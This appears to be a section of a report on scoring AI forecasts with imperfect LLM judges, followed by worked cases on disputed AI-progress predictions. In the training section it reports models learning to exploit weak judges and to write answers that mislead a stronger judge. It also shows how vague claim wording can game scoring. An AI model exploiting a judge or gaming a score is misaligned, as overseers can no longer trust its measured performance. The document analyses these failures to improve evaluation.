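The researcher also has to estimate the error rates. *Replication Markets* (2020), which tested this kind of scoring on predictions of art prices, calls this the remaining challenge. The most direct method is to compare a sample of verdicts with careful reference verdicts. Liu and Chen instead estimate the rates from how often one judge says yes, how often two both do, and how often three all do. This needs no reference verdicts, but it assumes that the judges make mistakes independently. If three judges always made the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and the method would find no errors to correct.

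### When the correction fails

A single error rate is misleading if one kind of mistake is more common than the other. Resolver agents that answer No whenever they find no reports will miss real events more often than they report events that didn't happen. Suppose an agent misses 10% of the events that happened and wrongly reports 1% of those that didn't. If 30% of the events happened, its overall error rate is 3.7%. If the researcher uses that rate in the symmetric formula, an event that happened counts as only 0.93 on average, and a forecaster who believes 95% still gets the best expected score by saying 88%. The formula with two rates solves this, but the researcher then needs enough checked examples of both outcomes to estimate each rate.

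The correction also fails if errors are related to the forecasts. Borderline events are hard to predict and hard to judge, so many of the wrong verdicts may fall on forecasts near 50%, where they barely change the score. Suppose half of the claims are clear, with 95% forecasts that all come true and no wrong verdicts. The other half are borderline, with 50% forecasts and a 10% error rate. The overall error rate is 5%, but the errors don't change the average score of 0.126. The correction would lower it to 0.101, making the forecaster look better than they are.

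Weather researchers have met this problem with real data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares AI forecasts of extreme heat with those of a leading physics-based model. The researchers had two records of past temperatures, and at some thresholds the ranking depended on which record they used. AI models trained on one of the records also scored much better against it. A temperature just above a threshold in one record may be just below it in the other, and such cases are also hard to forecast, so the researchers estimated separate error rates for ten bands of forecast probability. After this correction, the AI models scored better than the physics-based model on both records.

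Correcting by bands no longer guarantees that honest forecasting is the best strategy. A forecaster who knew the correction for each band could move a forecast into a band with a more favourable correction. This hardly matters for an already trained weather model, but it would matter in a tournament that published its corrections in advance.

On a yes/no question, every forecaster is scored against the same verdict, but a judge assesses each free-form answer separately and may make more mistakes with one forecaster's answers than with another's. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through a case in which a new system raises the share of correct outputs from 63% to 65%. The judge accepts 90% of the old system's correct outputs, 87% of the new system's, and 5% of the wrong outputs from each. The share of outputs it accepts therefore falls by 0.25 percentage points, and the better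 system looks slightly worse.

The share of accepted answers can be corrected much as the Brier score is, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends doing so. But using the same error rates for every system can make a comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates widened this false gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). Using separate rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, so a good matcher would distort the comparison far less. The example is still a good reason to check a sample of answers from every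 model being compared.

### When the same model forecasts and resolves

The most worrying errors are those a forecaster shares with its judge. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that AI will "replace" a publisher's translators, interpreting "replace" as doing most of the work. A second copy of the model, used as the judge, would probably interpret the word the same way and answer Yes, giving the forecast an excellent Brier score of 0.01. That score partly reflects the two copies' shared interpretation, since a judge using a stricter one would answer No and the forecast would score 0.81.

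Different models share many mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grading model, because shared mistakes counted as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. A forecaster that is more accurate than its judge could lose points in the same way.

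Bosse and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro agents to resolve most of their questions, and Gemini 3 Pro was also the best forecaster, with an average Brier score 0.015 lower than GPT-5's. Their main results don't test whether using the same model in both roles helped its score, but we can estimate how strong the effect would have to be to account for its lead.

Reversing a verdict changes the gap between two forecasters' scores on that question by twice the difference between their forecasts. Gemini's lead adds up to about 22.5 points over the 1,499 questions. If 5% of the verdicts, or 75, were the reverse of the truth, they would explain the whole lead only if Gemini's forecasts on those questions leaned towards the wrong verdict by an average of 15 percentage points more than GPT-5's. Only two of the four errors the expert found were reversed verdicts, and with half as many reversals the difference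 would have to be 30 percentage points. Both models also based their forecasts on the same research, which GPT-5 had gathered. The overlap therefore probably didn't create Gemini's lead, although it may have enlarged it.

Using a judge from another company is sensible but only partly solves the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. The paper estimates that the three judges supplied about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would. Frontier models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open-weight models (0.07). Choosing the better response is a different task from resolving a claim, so these numbers may not apply exactly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs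 as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge, and listed overly literal reading as one possible cause.

A person should resolve a sample of the claims without seeing any model's forecast or verdict. The researcher can then score each forecaster against both the human verdicts and the machine's. If the model that also served as the resolver is the only one that scores noticeably worse against the human verdicts, it has probably been benefiting from making the same errors in both roles.

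### Four ways to count an ambiguous claim

When a claim is ambiguous, correcting for judges' errors doesn't help, because the judges may all have decided reasonably. Suppose three models forecast five claims about the publisher. The last two claims are true on the charitable reading and false on the strict one, and ten judges have voted on each.

| Claim | Verdict | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
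| The publisher will buy an AI translation system | True | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| It will dismiss at least 30 translators | True | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| It will close its Berlin office | False | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| AI will have replaced its translators | Ambiguous: 8 of 10 judges say yes | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Readers will accept the AI translations | Ambiguous: 7 of 10 judges say yes | 90% | 50% | 10% |

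The researcher can annul the two ambiguous claims, or give partial credit by counting each outcome as 0.5. The other possibilities are to use the share of judges who said yes as the outcome (0.8 and 0.7), or to report one score for each reading. These are the average Brier scores:

| Treatment | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annul | 0.030 | 0.073 | 0.090 | A |
| Partial credit | 0.082 | 0.046 | 0.104 | B |
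| Share of judges | 0.028 | 0.060 | 0.198 | A |
| Strict reading | 0.342 | 0.166 | 0.064 | C |
| Charitable reading | 0.022 | 0.126 | 0.344 | A |

Each model comes first under at least one treatment, although nobody disputes the facts.

Annulment uses only the claims that everyone understands the same way, which is fair when someone else wrote the questions. But here it discards two of the five claims, the two on which the models differed most. Model C's bold forecasts might have been its best or its worst, but they don't count toward its score.

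Partial credit suits claims that can be half true, such as a prediction that a company will meet both of two targets. It works less well when the verdict is uncertain because a word's meaning is unclear. Recording the outcome as 0.5 gives a perfect score to anyone who said 50%, so Model B wins largely because it hedged.

Scoring a forecast against the share of judges who vote yes uses more information than scoring it against a single yes-or-no verdict, because it distinguishes eight yes votes out of ten from five. It also makes the expected share of yes votes the best forecast. A share based on ten judges is imprecise, however. If eight of them vote yes, the share in a much larger panel could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

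When the judges split evenly, this method gives a 50% forecast a perfect 0, as partial credit does. To fix this, the researcher can score the forecast against each judge's verdict separately and average the results. If s is the share of judges who said yes, this adds s(1 − s) to every forecaster's score on that claim. The ranking stays the same, and a 50% forecast gets its usual 0.25.

Reporting the scores under both readings gives readers the most information. In this example, it shows that the ranking of A and C depends entirely on what two sentences mean. But a model's score can fall outside the range of those two scores if a judge reads one claim strictly and the other charitably. A model that gave 90% to one ambiguous claim and 10% to the other would get the same total on both readings, but a far better or far worse total on a mixed one. The researcher should therefore also publish the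 scores for each disputed claim.

Most studies should leave ambiguous claims out of the main score, state how many there were, and give the strict and charitable scores beside it. If the same model leads on all three scores, the ambiguity doesn't affect the conclusion. If the lead changes, the researchers should say that they can't tell from these claims which model is better. They have to choose the main score before anyone sees the results, since otherwise they could pick the one that favours a preferred model.

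### Stopping vague claims from paying off

Annulment becomes risky when forecasters write their own claims, as a language model does in an essay. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 95% to half its predictions and 60% to the rest, and these probabilities are accurate. If every claim is clear, its expected score is 0.0475 on the first half and 0.24 on the second, an average of 0.144. If it words the second half so vaguely that the judge annuls all of it, its average improves to 0.0475, although it is no better at forecasting.

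Charitable judging rewards vagueness even more. If the judge finds some sense in which each vague claim came true, the model can give each one a 95% chance and score 0.0025 on it, which lowers the model's overall average to 0.025.

One remedy is to give each undecidable claim a fixed penalty of 0.25. An honest forecaster who gives a clear claim a probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is never higher than 0.25, so vagueness can't improve the expected score. In the example, the vague model would average 0.149, slightly worse than the 0.144 it would get by being clear.

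The penalty should apply only if the forecaster's own wording caused the problem. If a government shutdown stops a statistic from being published, the forecaster isn't to blame, and the claim should drop out of the score. Forecasters also shouldn't be penalized for flaws in questions that somebody else wrote. As with other verdicts, the judges shouldn't see the stated probabilities when they decide on the penalty.

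A penalty for vagueness doesn't stop a forecaster from making clear but trivial claims. "At least one AI company will release a new model next year" is easy to judge and almost certain to be true. The researcher can score informativeness separately by asking other forecasters for a probability before the outcome is known and comparing their Brier score with that of the claim's author. If they say 97% and the author says 99%, the author's score is better by only 0.0008 when the event happens. If they say 30% and the author says 80%, it is better by 0.45.

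The Brier score also has a part that measures how informative the probabilities are. Bosse and colleagues sorted forecasts into ten bands and split the score as follows:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on how common Yes outcomes are. Someone who gave every question a 29% chance, the share that resolved Yes, would have no calibration error and no refinement. GPT-5 Mini had a slightly smaller calibration error than GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), but its refinement was lower (0.067 against 0.076), so its overall score was worse. These figures don't measure whether the questions are important, and a model could have high refinement on trivial ones.

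### Training on a judge's verdicts

Wrong verdicts matter more in training, because a model can learn to produce them. Random mistakes seem to do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the small model Qwen3 8B to write short programs and rewarded it for passing tests. In some runs they picked groups of attempts at the same problem at random and reversed all the results in each group. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached with correct results. At the 20% rate, however, the margin of error allows a loss of about three points. These random reversals multiply the average learning signal by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of groups reversed, but leave its direction unchanged.

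A judge with consistent weaknesses did much more damage. The researchers replaced the tests with a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, that predicted whether each program would pass. The true score peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.900 with real tests, then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a larger judge, the true score peaked at 0.871. The researchers did only one run with each judge, and the experiment doesn't show exactly what the trained model learned to exploit.

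*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern for tasks with no tests to run. Models trained with ordinary LLM judges received higher and higher scores from those judges, while a stronger "gold-standard" judge gave them lower scores. Models trained with reasoning judges scored highly with the gold-standard judge too, but partly because they had learned to write answers that misled it. A second judge is therefore a useful check, but its approval doesn't prove that the answers are good.

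Forecasting models may be less exposed to this when their answers are short, like the names and places Chandak and colleagues used. A model trained to write longer forecasts would have more room to find phrases that a judge accepts too easily.

Training on yes/no verdicts can also teach a model to predict its resolver's mistakes, such as a No for an event that happened but got little coverage. The model will look well calibrated as long as the same resolver judges the final test. To catch this, people should check verdicts from the beginning and end of training, including some on obscure events. If the resolver accepts more wrong answers at the end than at the beginning, part of the apparent improvement comes from its mistakes.

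## Worked cases: disputed claims about AI progress

Disputes about AI progress often concern predictions whose deadlines have passed. A judge can make the verdict on such a prediction easier to check by publishing a short record of the prediction's original wording and date, its possible readings, the evidence, the verdict under each reading, the judge's confidence, and what would change the verdict. The evidence needs dates too, because a prediction can be false at its deadline and come true later.

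### Whether AI was writing 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, how AI would affect jobs. Amodei described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "we'll be there in three to six months". He also said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The latest deadline for the first prediction was therefore 10 September 2025, and the deadline for the second was 10 March 2026.

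Press reports made both predictions firmer. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the first as "90% of all the code produced", and a photo caption said AI would be writing all code within a year, omitting Amodei's "may". The number of engineers at Anthropic doesn't affect the verdict, because Amodei said in the same answer that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. Some people nonetheless thought the prediction had failed because Anthropic hadn't dismissed 90% of its engineers.

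He didn't specify in that sentence whose code he meant or how to count it. The question was about employment, so the natural reading is code in general. But he introduced the claim with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience. A judge could count every line written, or only the lines a team merges into its shared codebase. Surveys often also count code that AI "significantly assisted", which is a looser standard than counting only code it wrote.

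For code in general, the prediction was false at its deadline. Even at Google, which develops its own AI models, AI generated about 50% of new code in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a survey by the software company Sonar in which programmers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Everyone in the survey had used AI at work, so the figure for all programmers was probably lower. EconoTimes warns against averaging such figures because they measure different things, but none of them is close to 90%, so a judge doesn't need an average.

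Public code is less useful than these estimates, although it looks like a more direct source. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15% to 19% of projects on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, showed traces of AI coding agents in mid-October 2025. That figure includes projects with only a handful of AI-written changes. The traces also miss much of what agents write. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, used several methods to identify 850,157 commits (saved sets of changes) by Anthropic's agent Claude Code. Looking up known bot accounts, the signal most such studies rely on, found only 3.3% of those commits.

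**Anthropic's own code.** A month after the deadline, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, charitably assumed that the prediction was only about Anthropic. The author estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the company's merged lines, and around 90% on a minority of teams. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code was counted, including scripts run only once.

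Amodei disagreed, telling an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. But when the interviewer asked whether this meant 90% of all the company's code, he replied "on many teams" and "not uniformly". A claim about "the code" can't reasonably mean the code of only some teams, so he mostly conceded that the prediction had not come true.

Both sides had an interest in the verdict. If AI had reached 90%, Amodei would look right and his company would benefit from the impression that AI was advancing fast. The Redwood author had predicted that it wouldn't, and relied partly on private conversations that readers can't check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. If the share was still only somewhat above 80% in May, it is very unlikely to have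 reached 90% eight months earlier.

Whether the prediction has come true at Anthropic since the deadline depends on what counts as code. According to a footnote in the company's report, its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only merged lines. The Decoder nevertheless put "over 90%" in its headline about the report. The 80% figure may understate Claude's share, because Anthropic can't trace every line and some of the remaining lines came from automatic tools rather than people. For example, if Claude wrote 80 of 100 merged lines, automatic tools produced 10 and people wrote 10, Claude's share without the automatic lines would be 80 out of 90, or 89%.

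For code in general, nobody has a good figure for late 2026. Google reported 75% in April. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents in more than twice the share of projects that the same team's earlier study did, but it covered only new projects. Anthropic notes that GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion a year by mid-2026. If people were still making one billion commits a year and AI agents were making the rest, agents would account for 93% of commits. Yet Khosravani and Mockus could attribute only about 320,000 commits a month to agents by April 2026, in a collection of public code. These estimates are too far apart to support a verdict, and a commit can contain one line or thousands.

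**The twelve-month prediction.** Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny of Anthropic and a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher no longer wrote any code themselves. Two enthusiastic engineers' accounts can't establish what was true of a whole company, and Anthropic's figure for May shows that AI was not writing "essentially all" of its merged code in March. But Amodei had said only that this "may" happen, which is compatible with either outcome, so the claim can't be scored without a probability. In the same interview he gave a probability of "maybe 70 or 80 percent", but for a different prediction, about AI matching Nobel Prize winners within a few years.

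He gave no probability for the 90% claim either. The Redwood author interpreted "three to six months" as a 65% chance that the claim would come true within six months. On that assumption, the prediction gets a Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.12 if it had come true.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Claim | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (Dario Amodei, 10 March 2025) |
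| Evidence near the deadline | About 50% of new code at Google and about 50% of merged lines at Anthropic |
| Evidence since | 75% at Google in April 2026; over 80% of merged lines at Anthropic in May 2026 |
| Reading: code in general | False by 10 September 2025 (high confidence); undecided since |
| Reading: merged lines at Anthropic | False by the deadline (high confidence); close by May 2026, but no evidence that it had reached 90% |
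| Reading: all useful code at Anthropic | Undecided at the deadline; probably true by mid-2026 (moderate confidence, because the estimate comes from the company's leaders) |
| What would change the verdict | Monthly figures from Anthropic for 2025, with a published definition of what they count, or a reliable survey of code across the industry |

### The bet on image generators

A bet between the blogger Scott Alexander and a reader called Vitor had much clearer terms. In June 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, then the best-known image generator, was bad at compositionality, which means combining the parts of a scene as the prompt describes. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix this, while Vitor thought fixing it would take something close to human-level AI.

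Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reproduces the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image model available, which Alexander would choose, and generate ten images for each. He would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide. The prompts asked for these scenes:

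1. Stained glass: a woman stands in a library, and the raven on her shoulder holds a key in its mouth.
2. Oil painting: in a factory, a man looks at a cat that has a top hat on.
3. Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that has lipstick on.
5. Pixel art: a farmer inside a cathedral holds a red basketball.

Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He also judged DALL-E 2 more strictly than Imagen. He rejected DALL-E 2's farmer because it stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside it, but accepted Imagen's robot in a small hat as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer".

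Readers objected, and Surge AI, which sells human ratings of AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine of the ten accepted the best cat picture. The raters split five to five on the llama, because the object near its tail might have been a globe rather than a bell. None of them thought the robot looked like a farmer. Even counting the llama, Imagen had only two of the three scenes it needed. Alexander withdrew his claim in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 245*.

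In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected more broadly that nobody had publicly shown a machine that could relate the meaning of a sentence to its parts as well as a five-year-old can. That might have been true even if Imagen had drawn all five scenes, so he was objecting to the test rather than the score.

Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, then judged a second question, whether a model would meet the terms by the end of 2023. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) depended on Chen's "satisfaction", and the community forecast was 90%. In January 2024 Surge AI tested DALL-E 3, which passed only the cat and farmer prompts, and the question resolved No. A 90% forecast therefore got a Brier score of 0.81. Some forecasters were furious with Chen, but his team had a good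 way of checking the closest cases, which was to show two of the astronaut pictures to people who hadn't seen the prompt and ask them to describe what they saw. In one picture the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut. In the other the astronaut held the fox, but people saw a cherry or a tongue where the lipstick should have been.

In late 2024, Alexander gave a set of pictures from Google's Imagen 3 three out of five, which would have been enough to win the bet. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave the model four out of five, using only the four images it produced by default for each prompt. Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he waited for the deadline.

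On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model drew all five scenes on the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was "willing to call the ball 'red'" because the whole picture had a yellow tint. A stricter judge could have rejected the ball, but Alexander would still have won, since four correct scenes were more than enough.

Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had changed the terms to suit the models' limitations and had announced, retracted and re-announced victory without consulting him. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander accepted the criticism and apologised. The change in terms was presumably the use of robots, which Alexander had said elsewhere that they both agreed to.

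The written terms made the final result easy to accept and gave Alexander's readers a fixed standard for rejecting his first announcement. Naming Gwern helped less than it might have, because Gwern had a role only if the two bettors disagreed, and Alexander published his first verdict before asking Vitor. Chen's company then stepped in, although the terms didn't mention it. A clause requiring Gwern's approval before either side announced a result would have prevented most of this. The terms also set the test for 1 June 2025 without a rule for an early success.

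No judge could settle what the result meant. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He also argued in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that public examples are a poor general test, because developers can train on them. Alexander replied that 4o succeeded on new prompts of similar difficulty, and a commenter got a correct picture after changing the colours and shapes in one of Marcus's old examples. But Alexander reported that 4o failed on a longer prompt with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. If Gwern had kept a second set of five prompts secret until the deadline, the objection about training would not have applied to them.

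| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Claim | On 1 June 2025, the best image model will draw at least three of five listed scenes correctly, with ten attempts at each (Scott Alexander, June 2022) |
| Evidence | Pictures by ChatGPT's 4o model from 1 June 2025, Gwern's ruling and Vitor's concession |
| Strict reading: the ball must be plainly red | True, with four scenes out of five (very high confidence) |
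| Charitable reading: the ball may look orange | True, with five out of five (very high confidence) |
| Early announcement, September 2022 | False, with one scene out of five, or two if the llama counts (high confidence) |
| Broader claim: image models had mastered compositionality | False in June 2025 if it means any scene a person could follow; undecided if it means scenes about as hard as these five |
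| What would change the verdict | For the bet, a serious fault in at least two more of the five pictures; for the broader claim, results on unpublished prompts |

### Forecasters who grade themselves

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. Through the 2026 edition, the report had graded 69 forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if each partial hit counts as half.

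The grading rules are good in several ways. Each prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline, so it can be checked. The wording is never edited later, and every verdict has a published one-line justification. Every forecast counts toward the score, so doubtful ones can't be dropped to improve it.

But the forecasters grade their own predictions. They acknowledge this and advise readers to treat the partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". Their scores look much less generous than the 86% to 94% Kurzweil gave his own predictions. A modest score doesn't prove that the grading is fair, however, since the forecasts may have been harder than Kurzweil's, and an outside judge might have scored them even lower.

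The authors call a forecast partial if it was "directionally right but failed a specific condition". By that definition a partial hit is false as written, so 48% is the share that passed the original tests. The half credit rewards something else, a good sense of where the field was going. The choice matters most for the forecasts from 2025:

| Forecasts | Hits, partial hits, misses | Full hits only | Half credit | Partial hits count in full |
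|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 31, 8, 20 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 2, 5, 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All | 33, 13, 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The 2025 forecasts are either by far the worst group or slightly better than the earlier ones, depending on how much credit a partial hit gets. Five of the ten were partial hits. If partial hits had stayed as common as before, the chance of getting five or more would have been less than 1%. The authors may have written forecasts with more conditions that year, or graded near misses more leniently. An outsider could find out which by regrading the five partial hits from their original wording.

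The 2018 State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The 2019 report graded this a miss, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. The grade is right because the forecast had a one-year deadline. Its authors defend this strictness, arguing that it must be possible for a forecast to be wrong about timing.

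**Undisclosed training costs.** In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, and a year later they graded this a miss too. This verdict is less certain because AI companies seldom publish such costs, and because "training" can cover different spending. In the interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent a few million dollars on its model but billions on the research and development around it. A judge who counted only the final training run could reach the opposite verdict from one who counted all the work behind it. If they graded the prediction a miss only because nobody had reported such a sum, "cannot be decided" would have been more accurate.

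**The right trend and the wrong company.** The forecasters use their forecast about Apple and AI that runs on the user's own device to illustrate what their misses have in common, saying they had chosen "the right trend and the wrong protagonist". Yet their definition of a partial hit includes "the right trend through the wrong actor". If they graded the Apple forecast as a miss, they were stricter than their own rule. Changing it to a partial hit would raise the overall score by only 0.7 percentage points, but the example shows that the line between a miss and a partial hit isn't fixed.

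The same uncertainty makes the results by topic hard to use. With half credit, the reported scores are 75% for forecasts about industry and 38% for those about geopolitics. Only four forecasts were about geopolitics, so changing one miss to a hit would raise that score to 63%. The topics also add up to 57 forecasts instead of 59, leaving out one hit and one miss.

The hit rate doesn't measure skill either, because the forecasts have no probabilities. The authors say most of the forecasts concerned unlikely events. If so, a 48% hit rate would be impressive. They could test this by asking other forecasters to assign a probability to each of the nine predictions still open for 2027.

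| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Claim | The report's authors were right about 48% of their forecasts, or 57% with half credit (2026 edition) |
| Evidence | The authors' own verdicts on 69 forecasts, with a published justification for each |
| Reading: every condition must hold | 48% (moderate confidence, because no independent judge has graded the set) |
| Reading: half credit for the right direction | 57% (lower confidence, because it also depends on where the authors drew the line for 13 partial hits) |
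| What would change the verdict | Two outside judges, working alone, who regrade all the partial hits and a random sample of the rest |

### A forecast tied to a benchmark

A forecaster can avoid most arguments about partial hits by predicting a number on a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems, but people then tend to argue about what the number means. For example, *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of the tasks AI can "reliably complete" on its own was doubling about every four months, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours around March 2026. Anthropic wrote that if the trend held, AI could become able to do tasks that take a skilled person "days" that year. At that rate, the task length would reach 12 × 2^(9/4), or about 57 hours, after nine more months, at the end of December 2026.

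The measurements come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Its main figure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, but few people would call an assistant reliable if it failed half its tasks. According to a footnote explaining the 50% standard, the trend looks the same at 80%, though the tasks a model completes that often are shorter. A forecaster who meant "reliably" in the ordinary sense could therefore be wrong about how useful the systems are and still be judged correct on METR's main figure.

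"Days" is also ambiguous. It could mean two eight-hour working days, or 16 hours, but METR had already found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage "at least" 16 hours when Anthropic published the forecast. On that reading the prediction was already true when it was published, so a judge should prefer the 57 hours that the trend implies. METR also said that 16 hours was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Models can therefore exceed what a benchmark can measure before the forecast's deadline, and the judge then has to decide whether a score on new tasks can be used to answer the original question.

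Scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from the low single digits to near the top of the scale in about two years. Anthropic points out that scores on such tests often level off below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or impossible to solve. A forecast that a model will score 99% could therefore fail because of faulty questions, even if the model had every ability the forecaster had in mind.

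| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the trend holds, tasks that take a skilled person "days" could come into range in 2026 (Anthropic, mid-2026) |
| Evidence | METR's estimates: 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Reading: two working days, at 50% success | True, but already true when Anthropic made the claim (high confidence) |
| Reading: about 57 hours, at 50% success | Open until the end of December 2026 |
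| Reading: days of work, done reliably | Undecided, because the claim sets no success rate |
| What would change the verdict | A measurement on longer tasks, and a success rate that the forecaster accepts as reliable |

When a benchmark no longer separates strong models from weak ones, a judge may have to ask people instead. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had reached their ceiling by then, so the company based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.
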